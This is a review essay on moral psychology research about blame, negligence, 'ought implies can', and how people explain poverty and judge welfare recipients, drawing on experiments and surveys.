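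Monroe and Malle tested whether people are biased toward blame by studying how they revise their judgments. Such a bias should make people readily accept aggravating information and resist mitigating information. In four studies, participants adjusted their blame about equally in both directions, and on average they ended at the same level as people who had received all the information at the start.

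This is good evidence that people can judge strangers in short stories fairly, but weaker evidence that a manager can fairly judge a colleague he has disliked for years. Many of the replies to Alicke also depend on inferences that participants could have made but nobody measured. Spellman suggests in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that blame and causal judgment may influence each other repeatedly, which fits the evidence better than influence in only one direction. An observer may begin with a suspicion, look for causes because of it, and still drop it when he learns that the laptop was broken.

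### Accidents and false beliefs

How much an honest mistake excuses someone depends on whether people are judging wrongness or blame. Fiery Cushman showed this in 2008 with stories such as one about Jenny, who is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether she wanted to burn his hand, whether she believed the welding would burn it, and whether it did. As Kupfer (2026) summarises the results in *Mental states*, people judged an act wrong mainly to the extent that the agent wanted and expected harm, whether or not any harm occurred. Blame also depended on what happened.

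Outcomes matter even when money is at stake. Cushman, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2009) had one player divide $10 with another by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. One die was likely to produce a selfish division, one a fair division and one a generous one, but any of them could produce any result. The other player could then add to or take from the first player's earnings. The choice of die showed the first player's intention, but the rewards and punishments depended more on the result of the roll (Harvard Gazette, 2009), so somebody who chose the fair die could lose money because of bad luck.

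Liane Young, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues studied false beliefs with stories such as one in which Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. They varied whether she believes the powder is sugar or poison, and which it actually is.

| | The powder is sugar | The powder is poison |
|---|---|---|
| Grace thinks it is sugar | No harm | Accident |
| Grace thinks it is poison | Failed attempt | Murder |

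People generally judge a failed attempt to harm someone more harshly than an accident that causes harm, even though the failed attempt hurts nobody. But Young and Saxe found in 2009 that people differ in how readily they forgive accidents. Those who forgave more had a stronger response in the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region involved in thinking about other people's beliefs. In a 2010 experiment, Young and others disrupted this region with magnetic pulses, and participants judged failed attempts more leniently. The 2009 finding was only a correlation, but the experiment suggests that the region helps people take beliefs into account when they make moral judgments.

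Nobes (2023) notes that most researchers in this area have varied only intention and outcome, not how reasonable the person's belief was, so negligence could account for some of what they attribute to outcomes. *They Should Have Known Better* discusses a story about Cynthia, who drives through a large pile of leaves at her brother's request and kills two children hiding in it. An observer who hears how the story ended will naturally wonder whether she should have checked the pile, but would probably never have thought of checking if it had been empty.

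Young, Shaun Nichols and Saxe tested this in 2010. Participants blamed people with false beliefs more than people with true ones, even when nothing bad happened, and thought the false beliefs were less justified. In cases comparable to Alicke's, a bad outcome added no detectable blame when the belief was false. Jennifer Robbennolt's review also found only a weak average correlation, 0.17, between the severity of an outcome and blame. These results suggest that much of the effect of outcomes on blame comes from what the outcomes imply about carelessness. Carelessness explains the dice game less easily, because a player who has chosen the fair die can do nothing more to prevent a selfish result.

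### Ignorance and judgments of cause

Ignorance also affects judgments that do not seem moral. If two cars collide at a junction after one ran a red light, people tend to name the driver who ran it as the cause, even though both cars were necessary for the collision. In 2016, Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann found that people judged someone who unknowingly broke a rule to be no more of a cause than someone who followed it.

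Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, asked how far this extends. They took 29 published effects in which breaking a norm changes a judgment about causation, freedom, happiness, intention or a similar matter. They then added a version of each story in which the person does not know she is breaking a norm. One story is about a captain much like Aristotle's. In the ordinary version, he throws his wife's art collection overboard, and people say the storm forced him to. In another, he knows that stowaways are hiding in the boxes, and people are less inclined to say he was forced. In the new version, the stowaways are there but he does not know it.

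With 2,780 participants, Kirfel and Phillips reproduced 18 of the 29 effects, including 5 of the 9 on causation. For those 18, knowingly breaking a norm changed judgments by 1.25 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.44 when the person was ignorant. The 1.25 figure is probably somewhat too high, because they kept only effects that were statistically significant in the knowing version. Ignorance weakened the effects fairly consistently, but in some stories the ignorant person's act still changed judgments slightly.

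Participants in the second study also rated how relevant it was to consider what the person could have done differently. Breaking a norm raised these ratings by 1.12 standard deviations when the person knew and by 0.36 when she did not. Kirfel and Phillips suggest that an observer who considers only what the captain knew will see throwing the boxes overboard as normal and will not imagine him doing otherwise.

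Alicke's theory fits these results only if people give some thought to what the person knew before they want to blame anyone. If a dreadful outcome were enough to trigger the wish to blame, we would expect people to ignore the captain's ignorance. The results do not rule out that the wish begins a moment later and distorts later judgments.

### Why people punish carelessness

A negligent person does not mean to cause harm or knowingly risk it, so any theory that ties blame to bad intentions has trouble explaining why people punish her. Perhaps people are reacting to the harm instead. If so, we would expect them not to punish carelessness that causes no harm.

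In *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?*, Sarin and Cushman report that participants in one study assigned punishment to negligent people whether or not harm occurred. In another, participants assigned less punishment to careful people who caused harm than to negligent people who caused none. This is evidence that people don't punish negligence only because of its outcomes, though a harmful outcome could still increase the punishment.

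Sarin and Cushman (2024), in *One thought too few*, consider two other explanations. Negligence may be evidence of bad character, or it may result from an earlier bad choice, such as leaving a journal unread. They accept that these explain many cases, but not all. Sher's distracted mother, for example, may have a good character and have made no bad choice. They propose that people also punish the failure to think of something important, because punishment can teach someone to think of it next time, just as a mother who has been through this once will probably look in the back of the car.

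This gives a purpose to the blame that Zimmerman's argument rules out, but it does not show that the argument is wrong, because blaming people can be useful even if they don't deserve it. Blame also serves this purpose only when punishment can affect the kind of lapse involved. If the mother forgot because of a stroke, punishing her would teach her nothing, and few people would want to punish her. *Varieties of Negligence* (2026) argues that people judge negligence by how the failure of thought occurred, including whether the person lacked diligence.

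### Working back from blame

If people broadly agree about what deserves blame, someone who hears only who got the blame should be able to work out what happened. Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference from social evaluation*, tested this in three experiments. In one of their stories, Andrew, Amanda and George fail a group project, and Andrew blames George more than Amanda. Suppose that one of the two did not try, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that Andrew would blame George more with probability 0.8 if George was the slacker and 0.3 if Amanda was. Then the probability that George did not try is:

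0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 73%

In the first experiment, 50 participants received 15 stories of this kind. On average they chose the predicted person in 13.2 of them, and most participants chose that person in every story.

| What went wrong | What people inferred about the person who got more blame |
|---|---|
| Neither friend helped to fix a flat tyre | Was better at fixing tyres |
| A group project failed | Did not try very hard |
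| Neither friend answered a text asking for a lift | Had seen the message |
| Both players stepped on someone who had fallen | Did it on purpose |
| Neither friend came to a birthday party | Was the closer friend |

Participants treated inability and ignorance as excuses, so they inferred that the friend who was blamed less lacked the skill or had not seen the message. They took heavier blame as a sign that the person had neither excuse.

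In the second experiment, which was about praise, fifty participants saw maps of someone's route to work by way of a coffee shop, where he picked up a coffee for a co-worker. In one example, the trip took 23 units of effort, but going straight to work would have taken 13, so the favour added only 10. According to the naive utility calculus, the more extra effort he is willing to make, the more he must value doing the favour. Across the 48 maps, average praise correlated at 0.92 with the extra effort and at 0.68 with the total effort.

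Another 50 participants learned that someone had received low, medium or high praise, and judged which of two routes he had taken. Their judgments were systematic, but total effort now predicted them slightly better than extra effort did. Davis and colleagues suggest that working out the extra effort for two maps at once was too demanding, and that some people only compared the lengths of the routes. If so, people may use a finer standard when they give praise than when they interpret it.

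In the third experiment, three fishermen of different strengths each decide whether to fish or to clear fallen trees from the road to market. They cannot talk to each other, but they all know one another's strength and the number of trees. They can sell nothing unless the road is clear, and they share the money equally. A fisherman who makes the wrong choice cannot be excused by ignorance of the facts or inability to choose otherwise, so Davis and colleagues reason that he either did not care or did not think it through.

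First, 50 participants judged what one fisherman should do. Then 59 others saw groups that had done worse than they could have, and assigned blame. How much they blamed a fisherman depended on how clearly he should have chosen differently and how much his choice had mattered. A model with both factors correlated with average blame at 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the first factor alone and 0.73 for the second.

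Finally, 50 participants inferred missing facts from who was blamed. In one case, two fishermen of strength 1 and one of strength 3 all went fishing, and nobody cleared the road. Participants concluded that there was probably one tree if the weak men were blamed, since either could have cleared it, and probably three if the strong man was blamed, since he could have cleared them alone. The model with both factors again did best.

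These results show that online participants share enough of a standard to interpret blame from strangers. But participants in the first experiment were asked about one thing at a time and given two possible answers. An observer who hears only that Andrew blames George cannot tell whether George was lazy, knew about a problem and kept quiet, or was the only one who could have fixed it. The observer also has to consider who is speaking. Davis and colleagues note that a mother's praise is weak evidence of a good performance. Similarly, if the manager has always disliked the colleague, his blaming her for the late report is weak evidence of why it was late.

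## Whether people think that ought implies can

Someone who offers an excuse usually admits that she failed to do what she ought to have done. But if the colleague's laptop broke on Friday and she could not get another, perhaps she no longer had a duty to send the report, and so has nothing to excuse. That would follow from "ought implies can", the principle that a person ought to do something only if she can do it. Most moral philosophers accept this principle and often trace it to Kant. Since 2015, researchers have tested whether ordinary people accept it too, and have got opposite results from almost identical stories.

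### What the three words mean

The "ought" in "ought implies can" refers to moral duty, unlike the "ought" in "Little children ought not to suffer", which expresses an ideal without giving anyone in particular a duty. The duty also has to depend on the facts. *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* (Cohen, 2017) gives the example of a man who does not know that pressing a lift button will set off an explosion. Given the facts, he ought not to press it. If duties depended on beliefs instead, someone who reasonably but wrongly thought she could do something might have a duty to do it.

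Philosophers also disagree about how much "can" covers. *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* describes Ishtiyaque Haji's moderate version of the principle, in which the person must have the opportunity, be physically and psychologically able, and have some control over the result. Haji adds that "can" may also require know-how and motivation. If it requires motivation, a person could lose a duty by not caring about it. Southwood, in *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?*, observes that many of us feel torn about people who cannot bring themselves to do something because of deep faults of character. It seems unrealistic to demand it of them, but also wrong to let them off.

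"Implies" has three main readings. On the first, "ought" entails "can" as "bachelor" entails "male", so it is false that the colleague ought to send the report if she can't. On the second, "ought" presupposes "can", so telling her that she ought to send it makes no sense if she can't. On the third, "ought" only suggests "can" in conversation. Someone who tells her to send the report seems to think she can, since the advice would otherwise be pointless, but they can cancel that suggestion by adding "although I know you can't", so this reading allows duties that people cannot fulfil.

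### A promise that somebody makes impossible to keep

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended the third reading in 1984 with a story about Adams, who promises to meet Brown at six o'clock. At five, Adams goes to see a film instead, knowing that the cinema is more than an hour from the meeting place. From then on he cannot keep his promise. If inability cancels duty, Adams got rid of his duty by going to the cinema, which seems too easy. Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that Adams still ought to meet Brown.

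The usual reply is that the duty did lapse at five, but Adams does not escape blame, because he had already done wrong by going to the cinema when he should have kept himself free. Cohen supports this reply with the case of a retired governor who, through his own fault, lost the chance to sign a bill twenty years ago. Hardly anyone would say that he is still obliged to sign it. But the promise to Brown had a deadline, and Sinnott-Armstrong's supporters could say that a duty lasts until its deadline and no longer. The two sides would then disagree only about the hour between five and six. Both can agree that Adams is to blame and that he should telephone Brown, so it is hard to write a survey question that distinguishes their views.

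### The first surveys

In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, Buckwalter and Turri (2015) first tested inability that was not the person's fault. They told 80 participants that Walter had promised to pick Brown up from the airport, but on the day was physically unable to because of a serious car accident, or psychologically unable to because of clinical depression. Participants chose the best of four statements, which combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". "Obligated, but not able" was chosen by 80% in the accident version and 88% in the depression version.

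Seven more experiments had similar results, and it made little difference whether the statements used "obligated", "duty" or "ought". Participants attributed an obligation to a lifeguard who could reach only one of two drowning swimmers (93%) and to a man, paralysed since birth, who saw a girl drowning (95%). They even said that a man ought to save the girl when no human could have swum fast enough (95%).

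Their judgments of blame were different. In the last experiment, 79 people read about Walter's accident. Of those asked about obligation, 85% said he was obligated but unable, while 97% of those asked about blame said he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri concluded that ordinary people reject "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can". They suggest that philosophers believe "ought implies can" because they want to excuse people like Walter, and so deny that he had a duty at all. Buckwalter and Turri call this "excuse validation".

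Another experiment was meant to show that participants were not attributing duties indiscriminately. When a man was too paralysed to save the drowning girl, 78% said that he had a moral obligation to save her, but 74% said that he had no legal one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 61% thought he had no legal obligation even when he could swim to her, so his paralysis made little difference to judgments of his legal duty either.

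The depression story also shows how easily observers mistake inability for unwillingness. Everyone agreed that Walter was "literally unable" to collect Brown after the accident, but only 32% agreed when he was depressed, although the story said he was psychologically unable to. They also blamed him more when he was depressed, at 4.49 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.95 after the accident. So most of the 88% who called the depressed Walter "obligated, but not able" did not think he was really unable. The better evidence comes from the 13 participants who agreed that he was literally unable, 12 of whom still thought he was obligated.

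In the same year, Mizrahi tested the second reading of "implies" in *Ought, Can, and Presupposition*. Each of 93 participants read about a student or a professor who missed an appointment, either because of forgetting it or because of being stuck behind a locked door. They rated whether the person "can" keep the appointment and whether the person "ought" to. Overall they agreed more with "ought" than with "can", so they did not seem to find it senseless to say that someone ought to do what she cannot.

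Kurthy and Lawford-Smith objected in *A brief note on the ambiguity of ‘ought’* that participants may not have been thinking of moral duty. In reply, Mizrahi made the appointment a promise and asked people to answer "taking into consideration all the facts about this case". According to Cohen, average agreement on a five-point scale was 3.64 for "ought", 2.6 for "is to blame" and 2.03 for "can". Cohen points out that "all the facts" include the time before the door locked, when the professor had the duty and could still fulfil it. A participant could take "ought" to refer to that time and "can" to the time afterwards.

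### Does it matter whose fault the inability is?

Sinnott-Armstrong and others then tested a version of his own story. In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016), Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon at a place half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want lunch with Brown and stays at home until 11:45. Participants rated, from −50 to 50, their agreement that at 11:45 Adams still ought to keep the appointment, although he could no longer get there in time. When the car had broken down, 68% disagreed, but when Adams had stayed at home on purpose, 60% agreed.

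How Adams became unable shouldn't matter if people think that inability cancels duty, or if they think that duty outlasts inability. The result therefore counts against simple versions of both views, including Buckwalter and Turri's. Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant’s ‘ought implies can’ principle* (2016) quotes Sinnott-Armstrong, who accepts that many people find impossible duties unfair but thinks that morality is unfair in this way.

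In a second experiment, 195 participants read about another breakdown that was not the character's fault. Their ratings of "ought" correlated with their ratings of blame but not with their ratings of "can". A third experiment varied whether Adams was at fault and whether he had made a promise or only expressed a wish. People said he ought to do the impossible thing only when he had promised and was to blame.

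The correlations are less reliable than the difference between the two lunches. Among participants in the second experiment who accepted that Adams could not keep his promise, "ought" correlated at 0.24 with blame and at 0.07 with "can". Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, did the same calculation for the third experiment and found correlations of 0.40 with blame and 0.32 with "can". Neither pair of correlations directly tests the principle, because all these participants agreed that Adams was unable to keep his promise and differed only in how strongly they said so.

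### Changing the answer options

Kurthy and colleagues suspected that Buckwalter and Turri's participants had been summarising the story. Walter makes a promise and then has an accident, and "obligated, but not able" describes those events in order. The researchers gave 123 participants the airport story with one of three sets of options.

| Wording of the two main options | Obligated | Not obligated |
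|---|---|---|
| "Obligated, but not able" or "not obligated, and not able" | 88% | 12% |
| "Obligated, even if not able" or "not obligated, because not able" | 5% | 88% |
| "Not able, but obligated" or "not able, and not obligated" | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Reversing the order of the sentence's two parts nearly halved the number of people who said Walter was obligated, though it should not change the answer of anyone who thinks he has a duty while he is in hospital.

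Next, they gave 43 people the original options and asked those who chose "obligated, but not able" whether they meant that Walter was still under the obligation after he became unable. Of the 31 whose answers Kurthy and colleagues analysed, 23 said no. One explained that Walter "WAS obligated" but that the obligation was no longer on him. A few may have backed down because the question sounded like a correction, but most probably didn't.

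Four more studies used clearer instructions. Participants first confirmed that the person was unable and then gave their "personal opinion" on whether the person was "still" obligated "under these circumstances".

| Story | Duty remains: Buckwalter and Turri | Duty remains: Kurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Walter cannot collect Brown | 80% | 1% |
| A paralysed playground worker cannot remove broken glass | 88% for "duty", 98% for "ought" | 14% |
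| A lifeguard cannot reach both swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| A man suddenly paralysed cannot save a drowning girl | 88% | 27% |

These results probably do not depend on the word "because" giving participants a reason to excuse Walter. In the playground study, half the participants saw options without "because" or "even if", and 84% of them said that the worker was not obligated, compared with 88% of the others.

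Participants who thought the duty remained often gave reasons that don't conflict with the principle. Some said that the lifeguard should at least try to reach both swimmers, and one thought that Walter should arrange for somebody else to go. Others did not believe that the person was unable to act. About half of those who held the paralysed man to his duty interpreted his paralysis as fear, and one wrote that he needed to "pull himself together". Like many readers of the depression story, they treated an inability as a failure of will.

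Kurthy and colleagues accept that the inability in their stories is never the agent's fault, and that people may make an exception for someone like Adams, who causes his own inability. They also accept that excuse validation could explain their results. Participants who wanted to say that Walter had done nothing wrong could do so only by answering "not obligated".

### How long a duty lasts

In *How “Ought” Exceeds but Implies “Can”*, Turri replied with a study that asked people to mark when a duty ends. The 118 participants read that Alex had promised to deliver a document by 4 pm. In one version, he had to leave by 3 pm to drive it there. In the other, he could email it until the deadline. Participants drew bars on a timeline to show how long each statement was true. The table gives the average end of each bar.

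| How Alex must deliver it | He can still deliver it | He has a responsibility to | It is worth encouraging him to |
|---|---|---|---|
| By car | 3:16 pm | 4:09 pm | 3:17 pm |
| By email | 4:00 pm | 4:04 pm | 3:59 pm |

When Alex had to drive, participants saw no point in encouraging him once he could no longer arrive on time, but they considered him responsible for nearly an hour longer. Turri concludes that people use "ought" both to describe duties, which can exceed a person's abilities, and to encourage others to fulfil them, which makes sense only while they can.

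An earlier experiment with 120 participants supports this distinction. In the scenario, Alex's sister told him that he "ought" to deliver a package by 4 pm. When she added that this was no longer possible, participants agreed less that she was encouraging him (4.33 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.83 when delivery was just possible). They agreed about equally in both cases that she was describing a moral obligation (5.08 and 4.88).

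Turri calls the timelines a conclusive answer to the objection that people have different times in mind for "ought" and "can". They answer its simplest form, but a participant might have extended the bar to 4 pm because the statement said that Alex has a responsibility to deliver the document "by 4 pm". "Responsibility" can also mean being answerable for what happens, which would explain why the average bar ran past the deadline. And anyone who imagined Alex still at home at half past three may have thought he was to blame, as in the story about lunch.

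### Duty, blame or an ideal

People who say that an unable person "ought" to act may really be blaming him. This fits the lunch story, but not Buckwalter and Turri's results, since their participants said Walter was obligated but hardly blamed him. Turri also asked 202 people what Alex's sister was doing when she said that he ought to deliver the package, or ought to have delivered it. They clearly thought she was blaming him only when she was speaking to Alex himself about the day before.

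They may instead be expressing an ideal. It would be good if somebody saved the girl, whether or not anyone can, and this is the most natural way to understand the claim that a man ought to outswim every human being. It could also explain why more of Kurthy and colleagues' participants said the duty remained as the stories became more serious. However, in Buckwalter and Turri's follow-up about the drowning girl, about as many participants chose "has a duty" as chose "ought", and people do not normally use "duty" for ideals.

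A third possibility is that they mean he ought to have acted earlier. Hannon (2018), in *Intuitions, reflective judgments, and experimental philosophy*, repeated the question about Adams staying at home, and Cohen reports that 70% agreed he still ought to meet Brown at noon. Participants then chose between three explanations of their view, and 58% of those who had agreed chose the one saying that Adams "ought to have met" Brown because he should have left earlier. At most 29% of the whole sample therefore meant that he had a duty to do something impossible.

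Kyle Thompson had people think aloud and explain their answers in interviews. Eric Schwitzgebel, who supervised the research, describes it in *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods* (2022). In the story, Brown has agreed to meet a friend at a cinema at six, but at 5:45 he changes his mind and waits five minutes so that he will be too late. Thompson's participants gave ratings like those in the original research, mostly agreeing that Brown could not get there by six and that he ought to. But in the interviews, almost 90% gave explanations consistent with the principle that ought implies can. By "ought", some meant that Brown ought to try, and others that he should have left by 5:45.

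People asked to explain two answers that seem to conflict may reconcile them afterwards, so the interviews alone would not be conclusive. What participants said while thinking aloud is better evidence, because they said it as they were answering. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton argues that the problem is inferring a belief directly from two ratings, and that experiments comparing two versions of a story are safer. The comparison between the two lunches does show that fault affects what people say about "ought", but not whether they think the duty remains because Adams is at fault or whether fault leads them to think of the moment when Adams should have left.

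Overall, the evidence suggests that most people do not think an innocent person has a duty to do the impossible, and that a minority may think so when the inability is the person's own fault. The main exception is the man paralysed since birth. He was never able to save anyone, so participants cannot have been thinking of an earlier time when he could, yet 85% of those who saw the "duty" wording said he had a duty. Kurthy and colleagues retested only the sudden paralysis. Using their wording to test the lifelong version on new participants would be a simple way to check whether this result holds.

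### Can a survey refute the principle?

Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, argue that people's judgments can count as evidence against the principle. If "ought" entails "can" because of what the words mean, competent speakers who know that someone cannot act should deny that she ought to, just as they would deny that a woman is a bachelor. Most participants in the studies available at the time did not deny it. Philosophers could reply that they use "ought" in a special sense, but Henne and colleagues answer that the philosophers' theories would then not address the questions other people ask about right and wrong.

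Cohen replies that truths about meaning need not be obvious. A speaker can know how to use a word and still say things that conflict with its meaning, especially when a question is confusing. This is fair, but it makes the principle harder to test. Philosophers who defend the principle by appealing to intuition also cannot dismiss everyone who finds it unintuitive. Mizrahi adds that they cannot simply appeal to expert opinion, because the experts disagree.

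Surveys matter less if the case for the principle does not rest on the meaning of words. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024) sets out R. M. Hare's argument that the principle would explain why people cannot rationally deliberate about doing what they know is impossible. Even a perfect survey would not affect this argument, just as people's poor answers to the puzzle about two coins and a light bulb don't cast doubt on the rules of probability. The paper itself argues that the principle is true in some contexts and false in others. That would explain the survey results, since someone deciding what to do at 5:50 needs to know what is still possible, while someone judging Brown afterwards does not. In a 2018 lecture, *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, van Inwagen also separates what the surveys show about people from what they show about the principle.

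### What "could not" changes

If people can still have a duty after they become unable to fulfil it, the colleague whose laptop broke and the colleague who did not feel like writing the report failed in the same duty, though only the second is to blame. Otherwise, only the second failed in a duty. Either way, the first colleague should tell the manager what happened and send the report once she has a working computer. Apologising for the missing report makes more sense if she still had the duty, though people also apologise for things they could not help.

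The difference matters more to someone inferring from other people's remarks why the report is missing. If the manager says she is to blame, the listener can infer that he thinks she could have sent it. If he tells her on Friday afternoon that she ought to send it, he probably thinks she still can. But if he says on Monday that she ought to have sent it, he may already know about the laptop.

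## Effort and circumstance in judgments of poverty and unemployment

Voters forming an opinion on unemployment benefit have to explain why millions of people they will never meet are out of work. They ask whether these people could not find work or did not want it. Their answer affects what they are willing to pay for because, as Weiner argued, people tend to feel angry with those who could have avoided their need and sympathetic towards those who could not.

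### Blaming people, systems or luck

In 1972 the sociologist Joe Feagin divided Americans' explanations of poverty into three classes. In individual explanations, poverty results from poor people's lack of effort, thrift or morals. In structural ones, it results from low wages, bad schools, discrimination or a shortage of jobs, and in fatalistic ones, from misfortunes such as illness. Later researchers have used and adapted this scheme, according to *Welfare Policy Preferences*.

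Explanations in the same one of Feagin's classes may involve ignorance, inability or lack of desire. In Tribune Chronicle's *Most adults think individual choices keep people in poverty, poll finds* (2025), a 22-year-old gave unpaid credit card debt as an example of a poor financial choice. Someone may run up this debt because she does not understand how the interest grows, because she has no other way to pay the rent, or because she would rather spend now than save. Structural explanations are just as mixed, since a bad school can leave people without knowledge or skill, while a shortage of jobs takes away the opportunity to use them.

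Calnitsky (2018) points out that the reasons one person is more likely to be poor than another do not explain why poverty exists. Suppose ten people apply for eight jobs, and employers hire those who prepare best. Lack of preparation explains which two remain unemployed, but if those two had prepared harder, two others would have missed out. An observer can correctly conclude that either unemployed applicant could have got a job by trying harder, but would be wrong to conclude that nobody would be unemployed if everyone tried harder.

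### What surveys have found

People's answers depend a good deal on the question. PRB's *American Attitudes About Poverty and the Poor* reports a 2001 poll that asked nearly 2,000 Americans to choose the bigger cause of poverty. 48% chose "people not doing enough" to help themselves, and 45% chose circumstances beyond their control. About half of the better-off respondents said that the poor were not doing enough, compared with about 39% of the poor.

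A more recent poll, AP-NORC's *Many Believe Poverty and Homelessness Are Increasing* (2025), let people name several causes. About 60% of the 1,121 American adults surveyed called personal choices a "major factor" in why people remain in poverty. Just under half said the same about unfair systems, and about 40% said it about a lack of government support. The Tribune Chronicle reports that 77% of Republicans, 56% of independents and 49% of Democrats called personal choices a major factor.

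This is compatible with Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Point to Circumstances, Not Work Ethic*, despite the apparent contradiction. "Personal choices" covers much more than how hard people work, and someone who calls choices a major factor may think that circumstances matter more. YouGov's *The Times Poll* (2026), a January 2026 survey of 1,821 adults, asked, "Do you think the American Dream exists?" In response, 38% said that it exists for everyone, and 21% said that it does not exist. This question measures beliefs about opportunity, and someone who thinks that everyone has a chance may not think that poor people wasted theirs.

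People can blame the poor for their poverty and still support helping them. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% said the federal government was responsible for addressing poverty, and 54% said it spent too little on people in need. According to The Hill, Bruce Meyer, a professor who helped design the poll, thinks many people want the government to help "even when individuals aren't blameless".

People also combine explanations that Feagin classified separately. *A Comparison of Black, Latino, and White Beliefs* (1996) found that Black and Latino residents of southern California rated both individual and structural causes as more important than white residents did. Most studies reviewed in *Causal Attributions for Poverty and their Correlates* found that middle-class people favoured individual explanations, while poor people favoured structural ones. In a survey by ideas42, a behavioural research organisation,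 only 5–10% said that people in poverty were dishonest or unintelligent, though the organisation notes that others may have been reluctant to say so.

People blame circumstances more for poverty when many become poor at once. *Welfare Policy Preferences* mentions that explanations blaming society surged between 2009 and 2014, after the financial crisis. PsyPost's *Study suggests the COVID-19 pandemic has altered Americans' attitudes toward inequality* describes a similar shift during the pandemic. Both shifts are reasonable by Kelley's test, because when millions of people lose their jobs in the same month, the economy is a more likely cause than a sudden drop in effort.

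### Lazy or unlucky

People usually oppose welfare if they think recipients could work but prefer not to, and support it if they see recipients as victims of bad luck. Petersen, Sznycer and colleagues (2012), in *Who Deserves Help?*, looked for this pattern in survey data from 49 countries. In all but one, people who blamed poverty on laziness were reliably more opposed to government efforts to reduce it. Many of these countries have neither American individualism nor benefits that go only to the poor, to which other scholars had attributed the pattern.

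Petersen and colleagues propose that the pattern is much older than the welfare state. Hunters often come home with nothing, so for most of human history people could protect themselves by sharing food. Sharing works only if those who receive also contribute when they can, so Petersen and colleagues argue that people evolved to look for signs of effort. A hunter's success is a poor sign of effort. Suppose a hunter comes back empty-handed on 70% of the days he tries and on every day he doesn't. If his neighbours initially think there is a 10% chance that he isn't trying, one empty-handed return should raise that only to 14%. They would learn much more from seeing him asleep under a tree all morning.

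On this account, compassion leads people to help the needy who are willing to contribute, and anger leads them to put pressure on those who are unwilling. Across four studies, Petersen and colleagues found that judgments of recipients' effort affected anger and compassion rather than anxiety, contempt or disgust, and that these two emotions linked perceived effort to opinions about welfare. This held in the United States and Denmark, regardless of political ideology. The studies are stronger evidence for the role of these emotions than for their evolutionary origin, because Weiner's theory also predicts anger and sympathy without relying on an evolutionary explanation.

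Conservatives are more likely than liberals to attribute a welfare recipient's need to laziness. But Petersen and others found in 2011 that egalitarians and their opponents made the same judgments about specific recipients, even though they disagreed about recipients in general.

### When Danes and Americans agree

*Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (Aarøe and Petersen, 2014) tested whether information about one person could also remove a difference between countries. About 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Danes each read one of three descriptions of a man on social welfare. The first gave no other information. The second said that he had always had a job until he was injured at work, and was very motivated to find another. The third said that he was clearly lazy and could not be bothered to look for work. Participants then said whether welfare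 rules should be stricter for people like him.

When they knew only that a man was on welfare, Americans wanted stricter rules than Danes did. Americans were also more likely to associate welfare with laziness. The difference between the countries disappeared when the description said the man was injured or lazy. People in both countries wanted to help the injured man and to be strict with the lazy one.

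Suppose that, before seeing evidence about a man on welfare, an American thinks there is a 50% chance that he is unlucky rather than lazy, and a Dane thinks there is an 80% chance.

| Evidence about the man | American: unlucky | Dane: unlucky | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Three times as likely if he is unlucky | 75% | 92% | 17 points |
| A hundred times as likely if he is unlucky | 99% | 99.8% | Less than 1 point |

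The experiment corresponds to the last row, because the descriptions came close to stating the explanation. It therefore shows that Danes and Americans respond alike once they accept the same explanation. They might still disagree when given the ambiguous evidence that a benefits office usually has, such as a missed appointment. A voter choosing rules for everybody on welfare also has to estimate how many recipients resemble each man, and Danes and Americans differ in their estimates.

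The injured man was unlucky, had worked before and wanted to work again, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered most. The experiment also included no description of a man who wanted a job but did not know how to find one.

### Paying people for the effort they made

In surveys, participants may disagree about the facts as well as about what is fair. Andre (2023), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, controlled the facts by hiring workers to collect email addresses and randomly assigning them a rate of $0.50 or $0.10 per address. Workers who knew they would get the higher rate completed 16.8 tasks on average, compared with 5.0 for those who knew they would get the lower rate.

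Andre then asked 653 American adults to act as judges. Each saw a pair of workers with different rates and could divide their combined earnings in any way. Half the judges saw workers who had learned their rates only after finishing, and so had faced the same incentives, while the rest saw workers who had known their rates from the start. Judges saw seven invented results and one real one without knowing which was real, and Andre carried out some of their decisions.

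Suppose both workers complete 25 tasks, one for a fifth of the other's pay. If neither knew his pay rate, they seem equally hard-working. If both knew, the lower-paid worker seems more willing to work, and a judge who wanted to reward that willingness should give him more, but on average judges did not.

| When workers learned their rates | Share given to the worker with the lower rate |
|---|---|
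| After finishing | 44.1% |
| Before starting | 43.6% |
| Before starting, with judges reminded that pay affects effort | 43.5% |

Without redistribution, this worker would have received 31.9%, so judges did compensate him for the low rate itself, but not for its effect on how much he worked. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two rows runs from −1.8 to 0.8 percentage points, which rules out all but a tiny correction. When Andre combined this experiment with two variants, including one in which workers chose between working and watching videos, the estimated difference was zero.

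Judges knew roughly how much incentives affect effort. They estimated that workers would do 3.46 times as much at the higher rate, and the true figure was 3.33. But they did not know what a particular worker would have done. In another experiment, with 945 judges, Andre asked new workers to commit in advance to a number of tasks at each rate, and told some judges the results. Judges gave the low-paid worker 9.7 percentage points more when they knew he would have matched his partner at the higher rate than when they knew he would have done no more than he did. Judges who were not told the results treated him much as if better pay would have made no difference to his effort.

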